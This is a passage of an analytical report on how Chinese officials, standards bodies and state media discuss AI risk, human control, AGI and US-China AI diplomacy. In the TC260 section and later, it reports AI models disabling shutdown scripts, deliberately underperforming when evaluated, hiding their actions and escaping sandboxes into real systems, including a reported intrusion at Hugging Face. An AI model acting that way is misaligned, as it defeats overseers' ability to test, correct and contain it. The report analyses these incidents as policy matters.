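TC260 copied the new wording almost immediately. In version 3.0, published on 14 September, the principle on preventing loss of control ends with Xi's list of systems, his warning about abuse and his phrase about permanent human control, in nearly the same order. The preface refers to the "four questions of our times" that Xi had put to the conference, the first of which was how to get along with "thinking machines". Official documents usually repeat a leader's words, so the copying is weak evidence of the drafters' own views.

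The passages TC260 did not copy from Xi are more informative. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating itself, with models that learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It says people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and mastery. This is the idea behind the "intelligence explosion" in American debates about AGI, though the passage does not use that term or mention general AI.

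The drafters also describe behaviour that companies and researchers have already reported. Some models disabled or rewrote their shutdown scripts and carried on with the task. Some recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems. The drafters name no models, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which Outlook India blames on escaped OpenAI agents. Researchers said in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

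TC260 classifies these incidents as an inherent risk, a type of model behaviour that departs from expectations. It still lists the more extreme case, in which AI escapes human control, as a possible secondary risk. In two years, officials have gone from treating loss of control as a remote scenario to treating it as a technical fault that engineers are supposed to test for.

### Chen Yixin's list and the theory journal

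In a September 2026 article for the CAC's magazine, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported the article in English. The Hong Kong news site HK01 listed the six risks he named, in order and with quotations, in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.

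The word "control" in the English report is a little misleading. Chen's term, 防治, means preventing something and dealing with it when it happens, and Chinese officials also use it for diseases and pollution. He wants the state to control the risks and is not writing about people's control of AI systems.

| Text | Risks, in the order given |
|---|---|
| Xi's speech, 17 July 2026 | Inherent and secondary risks; abuse and malicious use; loss of human control; countries stretching the idea of national security; damage to cultural diversity; a widening AI divide |
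| Chen's article, September 2026 | Threats to political security; more powerful cyberattacks; espionage and leaks; technological monopoly by other countries; strain on social governance; changes in warfare |
| TC260's framework, 14 September 2026 | Inherent weaknesses, including supply cut-offs; risks in use, beginning with agents, robots and cyberattacks; secondary effects, including escape from human control |

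Chen puts political security first. He writes that hostile forces can use fake videos, generated articles and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk, and that this directly threatens China's political system and ideology. On cyberattacks, he names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and says attack and defence have entered a stage of "AI against AI". He blames leaks partly on careless Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products.

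His six risks cover content, security and supply, three of the four senses of "controllable". He does not list loss of human command, even though Xi had spoken of it two months earlier and TC260 published its third framework in the same week that China Daily reported the article. The closest risk on his list is fully automated cyberattack, where the danger is what an enemy might do with the system. His remedies begin with upholding the Party's overall leadership, followed by better coordination between agencies and earlier warning of risks.

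Chen's article shows that a senior official could set out the main risks of AI in September 2026 without mentioning AI escaping human control, which would be surprising if the leadership had made it a required part of the formula. The omission doesn't show that Chen rejects the idea, since a security minister writes about what his ministry does.

The Party's main theory journal published an essay with a different kind of argument on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech. Arcesati reads it as a sign, if taken at face value, that the Party is leaning towards a wider idea of human control, one that includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power in the age of AI. "Subjectivity" here probably means people's standing as those who think and decide. People could lose some of this control even if every machine obeyed them, for example if a student let a chatbot form all her opinions.

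### Whether leaders mean alignment

Arcesati doubts that China's leaders are concerned about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it, since neither the speech nor other signals make this clear. The one hint she sees is Xi's word "inherent", which might refer to flaws in the design of models. But TC260 puts so much into the "inherent" category that the hint is weaker than she allows. She also notes that the speech could lead to tighter regulation of industry just as easily as to more technical safety research.

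Lu describes "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Leaders used to leave safety for the end of their remarks, or mention it in passing with other governance topics, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She thinks that while Chinese models lagged, officials regarded the dangers of foundation models as distant and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she argues, officials have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

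Lu and Arcesati are mostly answering different questions. Lu describes how much officials say about safety and where they say it. She is right about that, though early warning and emergency response were already part of Xi's 2025 remarks. Arcesati asks what officials mean by safety, since a government could talk about it more and still be referring to fake videos and data leaks.

Version 3.0 of the framework came out two months after they wrote. In it, TC260 says that insufficient "safety alignment" in training can leave a model unable to absorb its safety rules. It separately warns that a model trying to complete a task may deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions. These are standard examples of misalignment in the international literature, so Arcesati's doubt no longer holds for the standards committee or the regulator that guides it.

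Xi's statements are consistent with both a fear of misaligned AI and a general wish for people to stay in charge of a powerful technology. Even TC260 ranks its concerns in an order that limits how far caution can go. It calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and its list of harms that call for timely action puts human survival and development last, after citizens' rights, the public interest and national security. Outlook India notes that Beijing has not joined the calls to slow or pause development and has kept pushing AI into every industry.

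### What officials have made binding

Wen told the state broadcaster that the governance framework, which is not law, serves as a yardstick for regulators supervising companies, and that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. According to OhmyNews, the framework is meant to lead to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to companies' own procedures. Its provisions may therefore eventually bind developers, but through several later documents that have yet to be written.

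China's longest record is in testing models before release. Baidu and other companies launched a number of major chatbots only after the CAC's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But requiring approval for a public chatbot is different from testing whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or conceal its abilities. Lu wrote in July 2026 that China imposed only modest requirements on foundation models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. In September a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents was still being drafted, according to Outlook India. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

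The May 2026 policy on agents comes closest to giving instructions for "human control". Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in high-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, government registration and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan a national platform that gives each agent a digital identity.

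Much of this is still planned, and officials cannot enforce the mandatory standards until they exist. The policy also promotes the products it regulates by approving 19 specific uses and encouraging state bodies to buy agents. Giving users the final say is also difficult in practice. An agent that takes hundreds of steps to finish a task cannot ask about each one, and a user who approves everything without reading it has only nominal control. As OhmyNews describes it, TC260's guidance on agents is more workable because it requires human approval only for high-risk operations and gives each agent only the permissions it needs.

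A company can recall an agent that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded, and many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. TC260 acknowledges that users may be able to remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot update or repair every copy. Xi encouraged open source in the same speech in which he demanded permanent human control. Neither he nor TC260 explains how a state can guarantee control over copies it cannot trace.

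Official language on emergency response has changed little. Xi called for an emergency response system in April 2025 and again in July 2026. In September, TC260 still wrote of "promoting the construction" (推动构建) of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which suggests that at least part of the system did not yet exist. The agent policy requires developers to be able to intervene and recover, but this duty on companies doesn't establish who in the government would act if an AI system caused a national emergency, or what powers they would have.

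Regulation of services that imitate people is further along. Rules on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, two days before Xi's speech. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised humanlike agents as the date approached, so the rules evidently had force. They address a different danger from Xi's, however, one that can arise even when a system works as its developer intended. In its passage on robots that live and work closely with people, TC260 warns that users may mistake a machine for a person, become emotionally dependent on it or fall under its influence.

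The number of AI rules is a poor guide to what officials mean by control. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) quotes Wang Changqing of the China Internet Network Information Center as saying that the authorities have drawn up around 20 AI regulations since June 2025. It also reports that ministries have issued guidelines on introducing AI into schools, commerce and health care, but does not explain whether the 20 include these. If they do, a guideline that tells hospitals to use AI would count the same as a rule that limits what AI may do in hospitals.

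### A count of AI directives up to 2024

In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) tried to measure the direction of policy across a very large number of Chinese documents. They compared pairs of policy paragraphs issued at different times, asking whether both govern the same policy area and, if so, whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses the earlier one.

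Trained experts labelled 1,000 pairs by hand. The researchers used these labels to train Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model, to do the same task, and tested it on labelled pairs it had not seen in training. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The model scored 0.524 against the experts' labels, and two experts scored 0.527 against each other. The model therefore agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately.

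The researchers applied the trained model to about 66,000 pairs of AI-related paragraphs from national, ministerial and provincial documents. They formed the pairs mainly from successive documents by the same agency, reissued texts and passages with similar wording. Almost all the pairs date from Xi's time in office.

| Period | Pairs | Different policy area | Continues | Expands | Restricts | Reverses |
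|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Jintao (2003–2012) | 716 | 542 | 128 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Xi Jinping (2013–2024) | 65,311 | 60,951 | 3,109 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 |

Under Xi, expansions outnumber restrictions by about 13 to one. Chang and colleagues conclude that China's AI policy has not been the steady tightening that Western media often describe, but their definitions do not support that conclusion. "Expansion" includes wider coverage and more resources, but also more obligations and stricter requirements. "Restriction" means narrower coverage or lighter obligations. For example, they count the water ministry's staffing standards for rural water stations as an expansion because the standards added duties. Guangdong officials' exemption of several companies from a special electricity tariff for steelmakers counts as a restriction.

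By the same logic, a new duty to test chatbots before release would count as an expansion, and abolishing it would count as a restriction. The figures therefore show that officials keep adding to their AI policies and seldom remove anything. They do not show whether the additions were mostly subsidies or safety rules, so a government that tightened its rules every year could have the same ratio.

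Individual labels are also uncertain. When two experts both judged a pair to be a continuation, an expansion or a restriction, they chose the same label in only 7 of 20 cases. Errors of that size probably don't explain a gap of 13 to one, but they may explain smaller differences. The researchers point out that all 18 reversals occur under Xi, but this means little because about 99% of the pairs come from his time.

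The later paragraph changed the direction of policy in 9.7% of national pairs and 7.6% of ministerial pairs, but in only 1.6% of provincial ones. This fits the provinces' habit of repeating what the centre has decided. Among the provinces, Anhui, which held the general AI competition in Wuhu, stands out at 15.5%, compared with 0.5% in Jilin.

The data cover the year the CAC issued its rules on chatbots, but they end in 2024, before the AI Plus Opinions, the policy on agents and any of Xi's warnings about loss of control.

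## Competition and cooperation with other countries in official language

According to the readout of an April 2025 Politburo meeting, Xi Jinping told members to seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage. He also called AI an international public good and spoke of its benefits for poorer countries. Officials mostly speak of advantage when they instruct their own ministries and companies, and of public goods when they address other governments.

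| Date | Text | Wording | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Take the strategic initiative in international competition over AI | Ministries and provinces |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | "Win the initiative" in global technology competition | Party officials |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Oppose exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI | Foreign governments |
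| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Win the advantage; AI as an international public good | Party officials |
| November 2025 | Xi at the APEC summit | AI as a "public good for the international community" | Asia-Pacific leaders |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Seize the commanding heights" in industrial AI | Ministries and provinces |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Not a "solo performance by a single country" | Foreign governments |
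| September 2026 | Xi's talks with Donald Trump | Competition, but more room for cooperation | The United States |

The key word in official language about advantage is "initiative" (主动权), the ability to act on one's own terms instead of reacting to others. A country that depends on a rival for its chips lacks the initiative, however good its models are. The call to win the initiative is therefore partly defensive, and it fits the orders on chips and basic software that follow it in the April 2025 readout.

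Xinhua publishes the instructions to officials as well as the speeches to foreigners, so the government isn't hiding one vocabulary behind the other.

### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on selling AI chips to China. The Initiative states that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a standard Chinese term for American sanctions and export controls, to disrupt the AI supply chain. It also asks developers to keep AI always under human control, a phrase Xi repeated in July 2026.

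In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan has 13 points on topics including data, open-source communities, energy use and safety, and is not binding on other governments.

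Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi first spoke about it publicly at the APEC summit in South Korea that November, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. He said it could set governance rules and increase cooperation. The United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, and Trump had already flown home.

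In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi announced that the organisation had "come into being in Shanghai" and presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South. He did not say which countries had joined, what powers it had or how it would relate to the United Nations, whose "important role" he also asked his audience to recognise. A body based in Shanghai gives China more influence than a UN agency would, at least over staff and agenda, so promoting it may come to conflict with supporting the UN's role.

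### What Xi offered and what he asked for

Xi's first request was that countries encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and he called AI an asset that holds humanity's collective wisdom. He had opened the speech by crediting the scholars who met at Dartmouth in New Hampshire 70 years earlier with proposing the concept of AI. If AI is a common inheritance, a single country has less right to withhold it. This argument applies most to the United States, which has the most advanced chips to withhold.

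The offers to developing countries were more concrete. Besides training places, Xi promised to set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Thirty countries are to get access to MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. He warned against "new historical injustice", a phrase that recalls the countries that industrialised late or under colonial rule. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), the summary on the central government's website, directly quotes only one full sentence of the speech, the one on helping the Global South.

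Xi did not offer chips, computing power or money. Weather warnings can save lives, and a poor country may well need them more than a supercomputer, but a government that receives them still depends on others for the underlying AI.

In the passage on safety, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, though the obvious target is American chip controls. Xinhua's summary puts this demand in the same sentence as the need for human control, and TC260 similarly lists supply cut-offs among AI's safety risks. A foreign reader could easily think the whole passage is about dangerous machines.

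Beijing also restricts exports for strategic reasons. In 2025 it put controls on rare earths in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It had also banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That ban was under suspension in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese officials would answer that they were retaliating, but Xi's principle lets each government decide when security has been "overstretched", and he did not suggest a test that would also apply to China.

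### Whether the two vocabularies conflict

Official Chinese statements about competing with other countries mostly don't conflict with those about cooperating, because they refer to different things. At home, officials want advantages in chips, basic theory and industrial use, while they offer other countries training, applications and a part in writing international rules.

China can also gain an advantage by helping other countries with AI. Xi asked countries to coordinate their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. If officials in 30 countries learn to use a Chinese system, and their engineers train on Chinese open models, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there later. The aid may still be worth having. American software companies likewise give students cheap licences in the hope of keeping them as customers.

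The conflict between cooperation and competition is sharper over the best models. Xi recommends open source to the world, but press reports in mid-2026 said that Beijing was considering limits on exporting advanced models. If it adopts them, its openness will exclude the technology that matters most for the competition. Similarly, Xi asks other countries not to shut Chinese companies out of their markets, but Chinese planners favour domestic chips in government purchasing.

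### One dialogue with two names

The talks that Xi and Trump announced in September 2026 followed earlier ones under President Joe Biden. In November 2023 Xi and Biden agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, CGTN reported at the time. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House on this point. It also called the statement the first of its kind between the two countries.

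On 20 September 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York and discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. Afterwards each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points, and the seventh is about AI.

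| | American fact sheet | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 ("China-US AI dialogue") |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
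| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Apart from the terms, the texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated the substance together and let each side choose the name. Both present the dialogue as new but call the November meeting the "next" one, which makes sense if the governments were counting earlier talks. In Xinhua's readout of the White House talks, Xi speaks of "continuing" (继续) the AI dialogue.

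In the American title, "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, which he uses because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*, he asked other countries to adopt the name too at the United Nations on 22 September. The title is therefore not evidence that the two governments had agreed to negotiate about superintelligence in the sense AI researchers use, meaning machines that far surpass people.

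### What Beijing said about the American term

Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* noted that China neither confirmed nor denied this. On 26 September, a journalist pointed out that the American account used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked the Foreign Ministry to comment. The spokesperson replied that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects" the American wording (尊重美方的提法). Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the official English version of the reply.

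The spokesperson called the American wording a *tifa* (提法), the word the Party uses for its own set phrases. Respecting another government's *tifa* does not mean adopting it. In the Chinese text of the exchange, only the journalist says "super intelligence" (超级智能), while the spokesperson says "artificial intelligence" throughout. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that all sides could "seek consensus" in light of events. This politely left the question open, contradicting the White House's claim that the leaders had already settled it.

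Two days later another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred to "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", which is close to the 2023 wording. He called it an "important pathway" to AI for good and for all, and again asked for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo was presenting the talks with Washington as one part of a worldwide system, in line with existing foreign policy.

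Xinhua later adopted Trump's wording when reporting his remarks. In September, it reported that Trump told Xi that "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) concerns the future of humanity, although he had been campaigning against that term all week. In its readout of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, it reported that Trump wanted more cooperation in "agricultural products, energy, super intelligence and other fields", using 超级智能 for "super intelligence". The same readout still uses 人工智能 for Xi's remarks a paragraph earlier.

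Beijing may have stopped short of adopting the American term because its plans, directives and rules all use 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), and officials treat a change of wording as a change of judgement. The American term would also have caused confusion in Chinese, where 超级人工智能 already means AI that far surpasses people. The Foreign Ministry did not give a reason, so this is conjecture.

### What followed up to the Shenzhen summit

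Trump made clear as soon as Xi had left that the dialogue would not slow the rivalry. CBS News quotes him saying that America led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that he would "rather not integrate". The Chinese side stressed shared duty. Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster, highlighted Xi's remark at the welcome ceremony that both countries had the ability and responsibility to "develop AI well and manage it well" (发展好、管控好). It noted that in most other fields the leaders had spoken only of strengthening cooperation or dialogue. *Lianhe Zaobao* reported the commentary alongside Trump's refusal.

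Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify for the incident channel between the two governments or what each side would have to report. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why these details matter. An attack that begins inside an American company's test could reach a Chinese server, and Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether a person had ordered it.

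On 10 November Bessent set out more of the American plan in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He had earlier mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These are close to the dangers TC260 described in September, so the two sides' agendas were more alike than their names suggested. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the channel was working.

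Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which affects the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reported that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

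Xinhua's readout of the 19 November meeting does not mention the chip rules. Xi said only that the two sides should constructively manage differences they could not yet resolve. The word "competition" (竞争), which Xinhua had used several times in September, does not appear. On AI, Xi asked for communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His wording had hardly changed since July, when the audience was foreign delegates.

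American officials described a more specific agreement. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints this beside Xinhua's general sentence about human control. Such a pledge would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments published the 2024 commitment, and the Chinese readout of 2026 contains no military commitment on AI. Until Beijing confirms it, Bessent's version is best treated as an American account of what Xi said or accepted.

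Trump's account was looser. He told NBC that both men thought at least minimal limits on the technology were a good thing, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HK01. At the APEC summit he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported. This position directly rejected the UN-centred system that Chinese officials had been asking for since 2023.

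It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, and Veja wrote that officials still had to settle the channel's details. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might be the presidents' meeting. That would satisfy the American wording but fall short of the dialogue Bessent expected, which would cover model testing. The summit produced a promise of an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

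### Whether officials describe a race with one winner

Some American officials and company heads think that the first country to build AGI will gain a lead nobody else can close. None of the Chinese texts in the table at the start of this section describes such a race. The two highest-level national documents that name general AI, the Politburo's 2023 readout and the Five-Year Plan, do not mention rivals in the clauses about it. The 2017 plan mentions both general AI and rivals, but in different places, and it lists general AI among the topics for basic research.

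The closest wording to a race is in the October 2018 readout, where Xi calls faster development of AI an important means of winning the initiative in global technology competition (赢得全球科技竞争主动权). But the competition is over technology as a whole, and the phrase does not imply a finishing line, because a country can lose the initiative and regain it.

The Five-Year Plan's "commanding heights" (制高点) is a stronger image of competition, since only one army can hold a hill. But the plan applies it to the use of AI in industry, where several countries can do well at once. The 2017 goal of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre implies that only one country can be first, though the planners did not say that others would then be unable to catch up.

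Fear that another country will win is easier to find in official statements. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, included technological monopoly by other countries among his six AI risks in September 2026, and Xi expressed the same concern more gently in his line about a "solo performance." Both seem to be referring to American control of chips and leading models, which Chinese companies were already dealing with, rather than to a future AGI.

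Chinese leaders talk openly about competition with the United States, but in published statements they play down the idea of a single winner. At the White House in September, Xi called both countries major AI powers and said that they compete but can cooperate even more. He said each should "play to its strengths" (各展所长) and the two should not guard against each other. Published statements may not reflect private views, since a leadership that feared losing a race to AGI would have reasons not to say so publicly.

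## How state media write about AGI and superintelligence

Chinese newspapers and broadcasters discuss AGI and superintelligence more freely than Party documents do, but not everything they publish can fill gaps in the official record. *People's Daily*, for example, prints both approved policy statements and interviews with scientists, and only the policy statements commit the authorities to anything.

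### Official commentary and hosted opinion

On 16 September 2026 *People's Daily* ran a commentary under Zhong Sheng, a pen name it reserves for foreign affairs. A week earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. According to *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *《人民日报》：人工智能不是大国的专利* (2026), the writer called this a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, and accused Washington of "technological hegemony". The writer also said China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against its AI companies. A columnist cannot threaten state retaliation on his own authority, so the piece is about as close to a government statement as a newspaper commentary gets. *Lianhe Zaobao*'s summary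 does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The state broadcaster's unsigned "quick commentaries" (央视快评) are also official, but they mostly repeat what a leader has said. After Xi's speech to the World AI Conference, the broadcaster ran *共同促进全球人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), whose title calls for joint efforts to make AI a force for good. The commentary praises Xi for facing the "four questions of our times".

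State media also publish opinions from outside contributors. Liang wrote *'AI Plus' empowers the development of new quality productive forces* for CGTN as a Tsinghua University scholar, with an editor's note that his views are not necessarily the broadcaster's. He recommends national scheduling of computing power, better datasets and domestic hardware, much as the planners do, so the note is not a sign of disagreement. CGTN's interview with Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is also outside opinion.

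The official standing of some articles is harder to judge. In January 2026 *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation between Peng Fei and the scientist Zeng Yi about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. Peng appears as 本报评论员, "this newspaper's commentator". That phrase marks an approved commentary when it appears without a name, but here it is Peng's job title, so the piece probably ranks lower.

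Peng begins by contrasting people's enthusiasm when they discuss 通用人工智能 with how they discuss superintelligence. By the first term he probably meant AGI, since he would have had little reason to compare merely versatile products with superintelligence. The Party's central newspaper therefore treated superintelligence as a fit subject for its readers six months before Xi spoke publicly about losing control of AI.

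### The *PLA Daily* article on AGI and war

On 21 January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, published a full page on AGI. Rong and Hu, who wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and the chief designer of the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

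An editor's note above the article defines AGI as intelligence "on par with that of humans". Rong and Hu write 通用人工智能 once and then use the English abbreviation "AGI" throughout. Their English translator infers from this that they mean the transformative technology, not general-purpose AI, which is convincing given the editor's definition. But Rong and Hu do not keep to that definition. They write that AGI may surpass people "one day", yet they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI". So some of their predictions are about a future machine, and others are about products that officers could already use.

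Rong and Hu expect AGI to change war mainly by speeding up science and technology. They also expect it to make autonomous weapons fast and numerous enough that attack becomes easier than defence. They reject the view that AI merely "enables" (赋能) existing weapons, as better sights or engines would, and conclude that the army must treat AGI as a priority.

Rong and Hu do not expect AGI to bring peace. They accept that better intelligence would reduce the misjudgements that some scholars say cause wars, but they think AGI could also make commanders overconfident. If attackers have the advantage, the best defence is to strike first, and each side has to fear that the other will. AGI would also spread more easily than nuclear weapons. Countries that lag behind may field immature systems, and cheap equipment may set off an arms race, as drones have already begun to do.

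Rong and Hu argue that an intelligent weapon deters an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire it, but that giving up this authority lets machines decide who lives. They cite an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in a simulation even when told to take a neutral posture. They credit the experiment to Cornell University, which only hosts the website where the paper appeared, but the translator confirms that they report the finding accurately.

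Rong and Hu give two reasons for caution about control. The first is that people may not be able to control a powerful AGI, a question they raise but leave open. This concern is familiar from AI safety research. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said he knows of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. The second reason is that people may misuse AI in moments of passion, so it must stay under human control. The translator finds this logic strange, and it is, because the danger in that case comes from humans. Rong and Hu also want AI to be "aligned" with human values.

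They still advise the army to embrace AGI boldly while staying cautious, and to learn how to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

The article has some authority because *PLA Daily* editors check what they print against military and Party positions, and they ran it in a long-standing column on "intelligentized" warfare, the army's term for war with AI. But it appeared on page 7, in a forum section, under the names of two individuals. Much of it consists of questions, and unlike doctrine, it gives commanders no instructions on training or planning. According to the translator, army writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models and linking AI to command systems, and nobody visibly took up the article's larger questions.

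The translator concludes that it would be wrong to assume China's top leaders do no strategic thinking about AGI. The article shows only that two senior military academics took AGI seriously and that the army newspaper's editors thought their readers should too. It is still useful because most foreign research on China's AGI ambitions rests on civilian documents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who found little evidence of a state-led push for AGI, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector.

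Chinese diplomats have since warned of some of the same dangers. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, asked governments to be cautious about military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Diplomats from many countries use similar language, so his statement is not evidence that the article influenced policy.

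### How Chinese outlets covered "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research, and a race between the United States and China pushes both sides to neglect safety. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone.

The popular Chinese technology account AI Era summarised the AI 2027 scenario within a day, and The Paper, a state-run news site, carried the summary. It included the scenario's predictions that AGI would arrive in July 2027 and that by December people would have only months of control left, but it omitted that the scenario was largely about a race with China.

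A content analysis suggests that this was common. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), written for AI Frontiers by a fellow of the research centre GovAI, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays, including "AI 2027" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Rivalry between the United States and China is a central theme of all four.

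| Finding | Share of sources |
|---|---|
| Took no position on the essay's content | 85% |
| Mentioned US–China competition, all four essays | 43% |
| Mentioned it, "AI 2027" only | 60% |
| Mentioned it, "The Adolescence of Technology" only | 18% |

These figures are weak evidence about state media. The Paper covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed another, but the rest of the coverage came from commercial outlets, technology accounts and forums. The "neutral" label also doesn't show what a writer believes, since someone who calmly summarises a forecast of human extinction may believe it or may simply want readers.

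The study found that some Chinese articles removed or changed references to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that names the CCP as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The author thinks writers and editors made these choices themselves, partly out of caution and partly because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. This is plausible because the original essays appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China, and most articles on "AI 2027" mentioned the US-China rivalry. A general ban would have left fewer such articles.

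The study reports no case of censors removing an article, but it could easily have missed some, because a researcher who collects articles months later finds only those that survived. Detecting removals would require saving copies in the first hours after publication and checking later which had disappeared. The study therefore suggests that a general ban is unlikely, but it cannot rule out selective deletion.

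### The July attack on Hugging Face

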